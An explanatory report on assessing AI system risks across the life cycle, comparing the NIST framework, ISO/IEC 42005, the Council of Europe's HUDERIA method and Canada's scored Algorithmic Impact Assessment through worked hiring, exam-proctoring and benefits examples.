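# Assessing the risks of AI systems across their life cycle

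## What is assessed, and at which stages

AI risk assessment means working out whom an AI system could harm, how badly and how probably, in order to decide whether to build or use it and with what safeguards. Companies, public bodies and regulators do it, in some places because the law requires it and in others by choice. They examine both the software and the conditions in which it is used. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, risks arise from a system's technical features together with how people use it, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with and the society around it. A program that is harmless in one office may therefore cause harm in another, or in the same office three years later. For this reason, assessors follow a system through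 its life cycle, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the joint AI vocabulary of two international standards organisations, defines as its evolution "from conception through retirement".

### One tool through its life cycle

In a hypothetical case, a software company, the *provider*, develops a tool that reads and ranks job applications. A supermarket chain, the *deployer*, buys the tool to help fill jobs in its shops. The applicants are the *affected persons* because the ranking has consequences for them, although they never use the tool and may not know that it exists. A *hazard* is a feature of the tool or its setting that could lead to *harm*, which is damage to a person, a group, an institution or society.

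| Stage | What happens | Hazard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The provider defines a good applicant as one likely to stay two years | Staying in a job stands in for doing it well | Able people who left earlier jobs through illness rank low |
| Data collection | The provider gathers ten years of the chain's staff records | Managers hired few people over fifty, so the records hold few | The tool misjudges older applicants |
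| Model building | A program learns which details of a CV go with staying | The model treats a gap in employment as a bad sign | Parents returning to work lose interviews |
| Testing | The provider checks the rankings against records it held back | All the test CVs come from people schooled in one country | Errors about people schooled abroad go unnoticed, and they lose interviews |
| Deployment | The chain connects the tool to its recruitment site | Busy recruiters open only the first twenty files | Nobody reads the application of a suitable person in 21st place |
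| Operation | The chain uses the tool for years | Shop work changes while the model still ranks by the old pattern | Applicants with the newly needed skills miss out |
| Retirement | The chain switches the tool off | Copies of the applications stay on the provider's servers | A leak exposes family and health details years later |

Most of these hazards existed before the tool entered use, and all the harms came afterward. At the design stage, an assessor has only hazards and forecasts to examine. An assessor can count harms during operation, but by then it is too late to prevent the first ones. NIST warns that risk measurements may differ between early and late stages of the life cycle, and that some risks are latent and grow as a system changes.

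The division into seven stages is a convenience. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has eight: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. For data alone, ISO/IEC 8183 (2023) lists ten. It separates decommissioning the data from decommissioning the system, which is directly relevant to the leak in the last row of the table. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC 5338, 2023) prescribes no fixed sequence. Stages can repeat or overlap, and a team can return to an earlier stage, such as design after a failed test. The standard also extends testing past deployment, even for a model that has stopped learning, because of *drift*, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to outcomes.

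Much of the practical difficulty arises because different organisations may be responsible for different stages, as ISO/IEC also notes. In the example, the provider sees the first four stages and the chain sees most of the rest. NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and deployers may not recognise that their use brings risks the developer never considered. The provider can test the ranking tool thoroughly without finding out that some recruiters stop at the twentieth file.

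### Risk, and what the formula leaves out

*Risk* combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. The usual formula is:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose 10,000 people who could do the job apply to the chain each year, and the tool wrongly ranks 2% of them too low for an interview. The expected number of wrongful rejections is 10,000 × 0.02, or 200 a year. If each counts as one unit of severity, the risk is 200 units. If recruiters also read a sample of the low-ranked files and prevent half of the wrongful rejections, the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, is 100 units.

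*Severity* is harder to quantify. Assessors consider how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, and whether it can be undone. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, applies these criteria to human rights. One missed interview is a small loss that the next employer may make up for, but a year of rejections is a larger loss and harder to undo. Many organisations grade severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the grade by a similar one for probability. These grades only rank harms, and a harm of grade 4 need not be twice as bad as one of grade 2, so the product looks more exact than it is. NIST defines risk more loosely, as a "composite measure" of probability and consequence, and does not require multiplying them.

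The formula also doesn't show who is harmed. One version of the tool might wrongly reject 2% of suitable applicants in every group. Another might wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants with a gap in their employment, who make up a tenth of all suitable applicants, and none of the rest. Both versions score the same because each produces 200 wrongful rejections a year, but few people would consider them equally acceptable, and in many countries the second could well break discrimination law. An assessor can see the difference only by calculating the error rate for each group separately.

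For some harms, nobody can estimate the probability. For example, if most large retailers bought the same tool, the people it ranks low might be shut out of an entire line of work, but there are no records from which to calculate how likely that is. An assessor who leaves the space blank, or enters a low number for lack of a better one, in effect removes the harm from the total. NIST cautions that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low. It seems better to describe such a harm in words beside the scored ones, and to say what evidence would show that it had begun.

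Assessors need a baseline even for harms they can count. Two hundred wrongful rejections might be an improvement if the chain's recruiters used to make four hundred. NIST asks for a human baseline but concedes that one is hard to construct, since AI systems do tasks differently from people. That difference matters a good deal in hiring. Recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one shop turns down may get an interview at the next, whereas a single tool repeats its mistake in every shop.

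### Harm to a person, a group and society

The ranking tool can harm an identifiable person, such as a cashier who spent two years caring for a parent, applies, ranks 300th and hears nothing. In principle, she could complain and somebody could look at her file. Harm to a group shows up only in the figures. If the chain invites 10% of suitable applicants who have a career gap and 20% of those without one, no single rejection reveals the difference, and the people in the group may not know that they share a grievance. To find it, the chain must record who has a gap and compare the rates.

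Harm to society is more diffuse. People may begin to tailor their applications to the software, or stop applying because they think no human will read them. Older workers may leave the labour market sooner. Each employer contributes a little to such effects and none can see the whole from its own records, so the chain's assessment of its own tool will probably understate them. NIST also counts communities, organisations, the environment and the planet among those that can be harmed, and points out that those harmed are not always users of the system. Here the users are the chain's recruiters, so a warning in the tool's manual reaches them but not the applicants.

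### Risk management and impact assessment

NIST takes its definition of *risk management* from the general ISO standard: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". The work starts before anyone writes code and continues until the last personal records are deleted. It covers dangers to the organisation itself, such as lawsuits and lost money, as well as to other people.

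An *impact assessment* is narrower. It examines and documents what a system does, or could do, to people and society. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on it. An organisation can include the findings in its wider assessment of risk, but the two assessments can rank the same harm differently. Wrongful rejections that nobody challenges cost the supermarket chain almost nothing, so they might rank near the bottom of a register of the company's own risks, even though they belong at the top of an impact assessment.

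Both practices are older than AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, and other countries followed. Privacy impact assessments applied the same idea to personal data, and the E-Government Act of 2002 required them of US federal agencies that set up new systems holding such data. Much of the vocabulary of hazard and harm came from product safety, as did the habit of asking how people will really use a product. The final draft of 42005, which ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025, shows all three influences. It includes guidance on aligning an AI assessment with environmental, privacy and human rights assessments. It also adapts the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from a guide on product safety, meaning a use that the provider did not intend but could readily have predicted,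 such as recruiters reading only the top twenty files.

### The NIST framework

NIST's framework, released in January 2023 for organisations of any size and in any sector, groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies throughout and covers policies, responsibilities and culture. At the supermarket chain, it would include naming a manager with the authority to switch the tool off. Mapping means establishing what the tool is for, who will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring covers tests and figures, such as error rates for older applicants. Managing means deciding which risks to deal with first, acting on them and recording the risks that remain. NIST recommends having a model tested by people who did not build it.

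Some of the measurements conflict. NIST lists accuracy, privacy and fairness among the qualities of a trustworthy system, and warns that methods for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, which in turn affects judgements about fairness. The ranking tool has this problem with applicants over fifty. NIST says that an analysis can reveal the trade-off but cannot determine how to resolve it.

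The framework also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, though NIST advises that development and deployment should stop where risk is unacceptable, for instance where severe harm is already occurring. Two supermarket chains could follow every step with the same tool and the same figures, yet make opposite decisions about adopting it. NIST says that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability or incentives that risk management needs. The framework is therefore a good source of methods but offers little protection to an applicant, who has no claim against a chain that ignores it.

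Version 1.0 of the framework is still the published text, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The notice still described the new version as in progress in August 2026, and news outlets had not reported a release by early December. NIST has also added to the framework. Its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a companion profile for generative AI from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. It is unclear how much NIST will delete. The 2023 text recommends demographically diverse teams and includes the environment among the things AI can harm, and both passages could plausibly be removed.

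Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some agencies still use the old term. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the new term.

### ISO/IEC 42005

The international guidance on impact assessment is also voluntary and is meant for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the official summary of the standard, recommends assessment from design to monitoring after release, with updates as needed. The resulting document covers the system and its purpose, the data, the model, the place of use, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and the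 measures taken in response.

The list of events that should prompt a reassessment is more useful for a system already in service. ISO/IEC lists changes in the intended use or users, the data, the system's performance, its operating setting and the law in the final draft, and advises organisations to reassess before they make the change. If the supermarket chain used the recruitment tool it bought to rank its own staff for promotion, that would be a new use affecting new people, and the old assessment would not cover it.

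The draft lets organisations triage their systems, using a short assessment to decide which are "high-risk" and need the full one, provided they write down what counts as high-risk. The short assessment can miss risks if it describes a system too vaguely. For example, a chain that described its hiring tool as "software for sorting files" might never assess how the tool affects who gets the job.

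## HUDERIA: assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law

HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The rule of law means that everyone, including the state, answers to public laws that independent courts apply equally. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, offers HUDERIA to both companies and public bodies. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. HUDERIA is narrower than NIST's framework because it leaves out risks to the organisation itself, but it goes into more detail about who would be harmed and whether the harm could be undone.

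The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has two parts. The methodology describes the process in general terms, and the model supplies lists of questions for carrying it out. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, approved the methodology on 26 February 2025. The Council says the committee approved the model's first resources on 25 February 2026, but according to the decision itself, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies only "took note" of them.

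Neither part of HUDERIA is binding. The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which the EU ratified in May 2026, according to the Council's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Official statements about how HUDERIA relates to the treaty are hard to reconcile. The preface to the model says that HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing" the treaty, but the committee in charge of the method, in comments to local and regional authorities, calls the model its "principal operational instrument" for giving effect to it (Council of Europe, 2026). Governments may use a different method to meet their treaty obligations.

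### Context-based risk analysis

HUDERIA has four elements: context-based risk analysis (COBRA), stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Organisations can change the order or use only some of them, but most would begin with COBRA.

Suppose a university with 20,000 students wants to buy software for exams that students sit at home. The software would monitor each student through a webcam and flag behaviour resembling cheating, such as looking away from the screen. Staff would view the flagged recordings, and a disciplinary panel would decide each case. In the first step of COBRA, the university would write down the software's purpose, the data it uses, how much people are involved in its decisions, who is responsible for what, and whom it could affect. That last group includes people who take no exams, such as a flatmate who walks past the camera.

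The university would then look for *risk factors*, which are features of a system or its setting associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The Council provides 34 questions, in three lists, for finding them.

Ten of the questions concern the application, meaning where the organisation will use the system and on whom. Assessors consider whether the system will influence important decisions in a field such as education or healthcare, how many people it will reach and for how long, whether the field has a history of discrimination, and whether the system will affect children. They also consider its use of energy and other resources. Heavy regulation of a field can itself be a warning sign. The Council's examples of size range from a chatbot at a local charity with 60 employees to an identity system for more than 50 million people. The university would be close to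 the "moderate" example, an employment agency that handles about 10,000 applicants a year.

The design and development list has sixteen questions. The first is whether something other than AI would meet the need. Other topics include how well established the technique is, the flaws of whatever the system replaces, cyberattacks, the data, the model and the tests. The university would need to know whether the provider's training videos include students with darker skin, students with involuntary movements and badly lit rooms. It would also need more than an overall accuracy figure, because if 2% of students cheat, software that never flags anybody is 98% accurate. The list also covers later changes of use. The Council gives the example of an organisation that uses face recognition first to confirm people's identity and then to spot petty criminals at a concert.

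The remaining eight questions are about deployment and cover privacy, staff training, possible misuse and how directly the system influences decisions. The Council warns of "illusory" oversight, in which a person nominally supervises but the system largely decides the outcome. At the university, a panel member who sees the flag before the recording and has three minutes for each case may just agree with the software. The rights of the staff who operate the system also count, since it could subject them to stress or surveillance.

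Next, the university would map the possible effects. The Council lists 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, with examples of AI risks and the relevant treaty articles for each. A separate table, which the Council describes as illustrative, matches sectors to these areas. For public education, which includes "educational assessments", the table lists equality, freedom of thought, education, culture and children, but not privacy. A team that relied on that row alone would miss the most obvious objection to filming students in their bedrooms, though it would probably notice the gap when it reached the deployment questions.

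### The zero questions and triage

COBRA also covers whether to build or buy the system at all. The Council of Europe offers six "zero questions" for this decision:

- Does AI suit the problem, or would existing methods do better?
- How far will the system meet the deployer's needs?
- Will its effects be fair across the groups it affects?
- Are the available data good enough?
- Does the organisation have the staff and money to control the risks?
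- How might someone misuse the system, or use it for something else?

The first question could lead the university to choose an alternative to the software, such as setting open-book exams, interviewing students about their answers or renting an exam hall. The Council draws attention to marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to the present arrangement. If human invigilators already cause five wrongful punishments a year and the software would lead to 20, the marginal risk is 15 more wrongful punishments a year.

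Triage then determines how much more assessment to do. An organisation can stop if the system is unlikely to affect rights, or if the effects are insignificant. It can also stop if it has abandoned the project, either because the risks outweigh the benefits or because the use is incompatible with human rights whatever its benefits. Serious potential effects justify continuing with the other elements. The Council sets no numerical threshold for these decisions and leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team.

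That discretion spares small projects paperwork, but it gives the decision to people who may already want the system. The university's team could reason that flags do no harm because a human panel makes the final decision, and end the assessment before any student has heard of it.

### Stakeholder engagement

Consulting the people affected is optional. The Council of Europe suggests that organisations first identify these people, paying particular attention to anyone who faces a disproportionate risk, is especially vulnerable to harm or has little influence over the design. The assessors then consider how their own background, income and place in the institution affect what they notice. For example, a team of administrators with home offices might not think of students who share a bedroom with a younger brother. The team then sets its objectives, chooses a method of consultation and carries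 it out.

The method of consultation matters because some groups are hard to reach. An online survey about exam software would tend to miss students with poor internet connections, who may also be the ones whose video freezes during an exam. Consultation can also produce objections to the whole project, as it did among Amsterdam's welfare recipients. Under HUDERIA, organisations can consider such objections when they draw up the mitigation plan, because the Council invites them to return to the zero questions at that stage.

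### Weighing a rare, grave harm against a common, slight one

In the risk and impact assessment, assessors first examine how each harm could come about and add any they missed earlier. They then judge each harm by its probability and severity. The Council of Europe divides severity into *scale* (seriousness), *scope* (number of people and duration) and *reversibility*. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, use the same test of severity.

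Suppose the exam software wrongly flags 1,000 honest students a year. The panel clears 980 of them and punishes the other 20. All 20,000 students also have to let a camera record them at home.

| | Wrongful punishment | Recording at home |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Grave: a failed year or expulsion | Slight for most: strangers see their rooms |
| Scope | 20 students a year, perhaps with effects on a whole career | 20,000 students a year, for as long as the university keeps the recordings |
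| Reversibility | Partial: an appeal can correct the record but may not bring back a job offer or a visa | High if the university deletes the recordings, low if they leak |
| Probability | 1 in 1,000 for each student each year | Certain |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an average. The Council also asks about a group's level of exposure, the proportion of its members whom the system harms. If 400 students have a condition that makes them move or look away often, and the software wrongly flags 160 of them, their exposure to false flags is 40%, compared with about 4% for everyone else (840 of 19,600). Reversibility also differs between students. One whose parents can pay a lawyer may clear her name within weeks, while another may have to leave the country before the appeal is heard.

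Which harm the university should deal with first depends heavily on how it calculates the risk. If it grades scale and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, wrongful punishment (5 × 1) and recording (1 × 5) tie. If it multiplies scale by the number of people harmed each year, recording scores 20,000 and wrongful punishment scores 100.

The UN Guiding Principles would lead to a different order. Under them, a company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The UN human rights office's guide to the principles treats severity as the main factor and probability as secondary. There is then a strong case for putting wrongful punishment first, even though it is rare, because it can end a student's education and a slow appeal can make the damage permanent. The university would still have to act on the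 recordings, perhaps by deleting them after 30 days.

In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe says that severity and probability should both guide priorities, and that any scoring method may take account of grave effects on a few people as well as slight effects on many. It doesn't say which of these effects should come first, so assessors have to decide that themselves.

For democracy and the rule of law, the Council suggests giving weight to effects that are widespread and long-lasting. It does not explain why, but the exam software illustrates a plausible reason. A student who knows that the camera is running may write more cautiously about the government in a politics exam. The loss to that student is small, but public debate depends on what large numbers of people are willing to say over many years. The same caution at every university in a country for a decade could do real damage, even if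 no individual suffered a grave loss. Duration here means how long the effects last, not how long the system is in use. For example, vote-counting software that runs for one night could put the wrong government in office for four years.

### Cumulative effects

The Council of Europe also includes under scope the harm a system can do in combination with others. Assessors consider whether the system could add to wider harm when systems with similar functions operate alongside it, whether it could reinforce a long-standing disadvantage, and whether it adds to a shared burden such as pollution.

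The university may already have a plagiarism checker and a detector of AI-written text. If each of the three tools wrongly flags 5% of honest students, independently of the others, the share of honest students who receive at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

An assessment of the exam software alone would report 5%. In reality the errors would probably overlap, so fewer students would be flagged, but some would be flagged several times. A panel might treat three flags as strong evidence even if all three had the same innocent cause, such as a disabled student's dictation software. The Council does not explain how an organisation could obtain figures for systems that other organisations run, so an assessor will have to guess more as the scope of the assessment widens.

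### The mitigation plan and iterative review

In the mitigation plan, the organisation records what it will do about each harm and who is responsible. The Council of Europe puts the options in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The university could avoid the harms of home surveillance by holding the exams in a hall. It could mitigate wrongful punishment by having two people watch the recording before they learn why the software flagged it. Restoring a student's position might mean erasing the finding and offering a new exam. Compensation, such as payment for a lost term, is for cases where nothing else works.

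Before deployment, only avoidance and mitigation are relevant, because nobody has been harmed yet. The organisation should still think about remedies at this point, because a student who does not know that software flagged her, or why, will find it difficult to appeal.

The Council recommends a plan for reviewing the system again after the first assessment, in every phase until its retirement and more often where conditions change quickly. Some triggers for a review arise within the project, including new data, a change in design or technique, a connection to another system, a security weakness or an incident that harms someone. Others come from outside, such as a new law, a different way of recording data or a change in how people behave. For instance, if the university began to allow handwritten notes, honest students would look down more often, and software that treats looking down as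 suspicious would produce more false flags even though nobody had altered it. The Council leaves the exact triggers and thresholds to each organisation, so the university would have to write any firm rule itself, such as a review whenever false flags rise by a fifth.

### What is still missing

When the Council of Europe published the combined volume in April 2026, only the COBRA resources were ready. Their lettering skips from C to E because the drafting committee considered a resource D but did not include it. According to footnotes, two further sets of material were to follow in 2026: questions and methods for stakeholder engagement, and guidance on roles and responsibilities across the life cycle. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference* (2025) for its technology committee set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for both. Procurement guidelines, a report on compatibility with other frameworks,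 and paperwork templates are due a year later.

The committee discussed a draft on stakeholder engagement in April 2026. Members wanted more attention to people a system affects indirectly, and the Council of Europe secretariat was to revise the text for a decision in writing. The guidance on roles was at an earlier stage, and a draft was due in time for the next plenary meeting. The Council of Europe's calendar for the committee, *Meetings of the CDNET*, lists that meeting for 21–23 October 2026. It is unclear whether the committee has adopted either text since April.

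The gaps affect the deployer most. Many of the design questions concern things only the provider knows, such as who appears in the training videos, and the university has no procurement guidelines from the Council of Europe to help it demand answers. It is also hard to tell how well HUDERIA works in practice. The Council plans an online platform to collect examples of its use, but the deadline is June 2027.

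### The dispute over scoring rights

Other proposals include the calculation that HUDERIA lacks. Interest in them has grown partly because Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. One of them, FRIAct, calculates the magnitude of the effect on each right, whereas a points-based questionnaire like the Canadian government's produces one total score for the whole system.

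Claudio Novelli and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), adapted a model from climate science. In that model, the risk from a flood depends on the water (hazard), who and what is in its path (exposure), how easily they suffer damage (vulnerability) and what people do about it (response). With the exam software, the hazard would be a false flag, and the exposure would be the number of students on camera. Vulnerability would be higher for a student whose visa depends on staying enrolled, and a fast appeals process would count as a response. Novelli and colleagues use these factors to estimate the magnitude of a risk in a particular scenario, and add a proportionality test to balance conflicting values.

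The university could use figures to compare two versions of the software or to check whether a safeguard had worked. An outside auditor can also repeat a calculation more easily than a judgement in prose.

Critics object that a good average cannot make up for a violation. Suppose the university scores the harm to five rights from 0 to 10, and gives 9 for non-discrimination and 2 for each of the others. The mean is 3.4, which looks mild, but a disabled student whom the software singles out has the same complaint however well the university protects freedom of expression. Defenders of scoring can reply that nobody has to take the mean. A separate magnitude for each right, as in FRIAct, prevents a good result on one right from hiding a bad one on another. But good results for most people can still hide harm to others under the same right. For example, a score for non-discrimination based on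 the overall rate of false flags would hide the 40% rate among students who move or look away often.

A more basic objection is that organisations should refuse some uses outright. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, argued in 2021 that the EU should base its AI regulation on rights rather than risks. On this view, an organisation that scores a serious violation is already treating it as negotiable.

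Human rights law gives some support to both sides. The European Convention on Human Rights allows no exceptions to the ban on torture, so torture cannot be weighed against other interests. It does allow a state to interfere with privacy if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim. Courts regularly judge such cases, but they don't add up scores, and they can rule against an interference because a milder measure would have achieved the same aim. Exam surveillance could fail on this ground if the university had a hall available.

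HUDERIA allows for both positions. An organisation can reject a system during triage as incompatible with human rights, without weighing its benefits. If the system passes, the organisation can use scores to decide which of its harms to address first. This order is easier to defend than scoring everything, because a good total score cannot then lead the organisation to accept a system it should have rejected.

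The Council of Europe accepts formulas, matrices, qualitative judgement and fixed rules, so organisations with very different resources and legal systems can use the method. But an organisation can also pick the calculation that gives the answer it wants. With the same facts, the university could rank recording and wrongful punishment as equal, or put either one first. It could guard against this by publishing its rule before it sees the figures. The Council encourages organisations to publish their findings, but does not ask them to commit to a rule in advance.

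## Canada's scored questionnaire for government decision systems

Canadian federal departments that automate decisions about people must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a questionnaire that awards points for each answer and uses a fixed rule to convert the total into one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more safeguards. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires the assessment. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, launched the directive in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Treasury Board has amended it three times, most recently in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

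### Which systems need an assessment

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones they have significantly modified since. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is in scope if it makes or supports an administrative decision, one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system doesn't have to use AI. A set of hand-written rules counts if it replaces or assists human judgement, and so does a program that only summarises a file for the officer who decides. A spam filter doesn't count. Pilot projects are in scope if their results affect real clients, but research on sample data is not.

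Some large users of automation are exempt from the directive. The law that created the Canada Revenue Agency exempts the tax authority, so it does not have to complete an AIA. The Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems are also exempt, although the secretariat encourages departments to comply as far as they can when they use national security systems for administrative decisions.

### The questions and the score

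The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions fall into six areas:

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, disadvantaged groups | 22 |
| System | Who developed it, whether a manual alternative exists | 17 |
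| Algorithm | Secrecy, how easy it is to explain, use of protected characteristics | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as a benefit or a visa | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, representativeness, bias, source | 55 |

The data questions carry the most points. Departments must say whether the system uses personal information, who collected the data, how sensitive the data are and whether they come from several sources. In the 2025 revision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat added questions about whether the training and test data represent the clients, and whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination. Its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists "unsure" as a possible answer to both, with a box for the reason.

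The points from the six areas add up to the *raw impact score*, with a maximum of 169. The mitigation questions, about matters such as consultation, audit trails, appeals and privacy, produce a separate *mitigation score* with a maximum of 77. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, it has no effect. At 80% or above, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The result is the *current score*, which determines the level:

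percentage = current score ÷ 169 × 100

Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

Under the 80% rule, a single mitigation point can change a system's level. Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points (79%), it stays at 53% and Level III. With 62 points (81%), its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II.

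### One assessment recalculated

When new information arrives about someone's unemployment benefit, Canadian officials recalculate the claim. There are about 300,000 such cases each year, and a backlog built up. Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible, trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the cases predicted to have no change and have officers focus on the rest.

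The department's published form, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, uses version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. That version had lower maximum scores, 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, which appear in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The points add up as follows:

| Area | Points | Maximum | Answers that scored |
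|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 | Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient (2) |
| System | 0 | 0 | None |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | None |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | Social assistance (1) |
| Impact | 9 | 42 | Partial automation (2); seven answers of the mildest kind, such as "reversible" (1 each) |
| Data | 18 | 44 | Personal information (4), several sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), use in decisions about the same people (2), four smaller items (1 each) |
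| **Raw impact score** | **30** | **126** | |

The mitigation score is 29 out of 46, or 63%, so there is no deduction. The current score is therefore 30 out of 126, or 23.8%, which is Level I.

One different answer would have put the model in Level II. Employment and Social Development Canada answered "no" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. "Yes" would have added three points, raising the total to 33, or 26.2%. In an earlier form for what appears to be the same model, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department answered "yes", and the model was at Level II. The department did not explain its answer in either form. Other questions and answers also changed between the two versions, so this answer does not account for the whole difference.

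On the question about vulnerable clients, the department said that people claiming unemployment benefit were not "particularly vulnerable". Public Services and Procurement Canada, which built an AI assistant to help clear a backlog of pay problems among public servants, answered "yes" to the same question in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*. It is hard to see why public servants with pay problems are more vulnerable than people who have lost their jobs. If the benefits department had answered "yes", that would also have put its model at Level II.

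### What the level requires

These were the main requirements for the two levels under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which match those printed on forms from version 0.10.0:

| | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert, with the review or a summary published, or a description of the system in a peer-reviewed journal |
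| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required |
| Explanation | General description on a website | Individual explanation when a decision denies a benefit or service |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on how the system works |
| Monitoring | Scheduled checks of outcomes | Scheduled checks of outcomes |

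At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department's deputy head, its most senior official, must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV one. At every level, the department must monitor the system, get legal advice and give clients a way to challenge decisions.

For claimants, the most important difference between the first two levels is probably whether a department must tell them that a model is sorting their files. The benefits department said officers would guard against wrongly closed claims by checking a random sample and recalculating any claim that a claimant asked about. But at Level I the department did not have to tell claimants about the model, and people who don't know about a decision are unlikely to ask about it.

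The possible loss was significant for someone out of work. In the earlier form, the department estimated that claimants who were owed more, but whose claims the model classified as "no change", would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. An average three times the median suggests that a few people would lose far more than the rest. The department omitted these figures from the later form.

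It also reported that the model identified "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. Since only about 10% of recalculations led to any change, a program that labelled every claim "no change" would have been right about 90% of the time. Assessors needed to know how many underpaid claimants the model missed, but version 0.10.0 had no question about that. The 2025 version includes one about the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

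### The case against points

The questionnaire shares several weaknesses with the *risk matrix*, a grid that combines a grade for probability with a grade for severity. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008) that such grids can give the same rating to very different risks. For example, if one cell covers probabilities from 10% to 50% and losses from $1,000 to $10,000, risks with expected losses anywhere from $100 to $5,000 get the same rating. Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order when the more severe ones are less probable, as they often are.

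The AIA adds points instead of using a grid, but it has the same false precision. The three points for public scrutiny and four for a link to another IT system are not based on any measurement. The level boundaries are equally arbitrary, and the published ranges leave gaps between levels. For example, a score of 32 out of 126 is 25.4%, which falls between Level I and Level II.

Adding the scores together also lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. In the current version, a system that scored the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere would have 52 points out of 169, or 31%, which places it at Level II. Under the 2023 requirements, no human had to take part in decisions at that level. A real system with such effects would score points in other areas too, but it would need 35 more to reach Level III. The mitigation score has the same problem. Consultation is worth at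 most 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody, score 67 (87%) and still receive the full deduction.

Not knowing an answer can also lower a department's score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the fewest points in that case. A department that bought its system may well not know whose records the provider used to train it. This is a strange rule for a risk assessment, given NIST's warning that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily low. Awarding the maximum points until the department finds out would be safer.

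The number of people a system affects barely counts towards its score. The 2025 questionnaire includes the proportion of clients the department will use the system on, so a tool used on all 200 clients of one programme would get the same answer as a tool used on all two million clients of another.

Defenders of scoring can reply that points, though crude, make a decision checkable. The benefits department published every answer with its points, so an outsider can redo the sum, find the answer that determined the level and compare it with another department's. That would be much harder with several pages of prose. A fixed threshold also gives a junior official something to cite when a manager wants to skip the peer review. HUDERIA lets each organisation choose how to rank harms, so it offers less protection against an organisation choosing the method that suits it.

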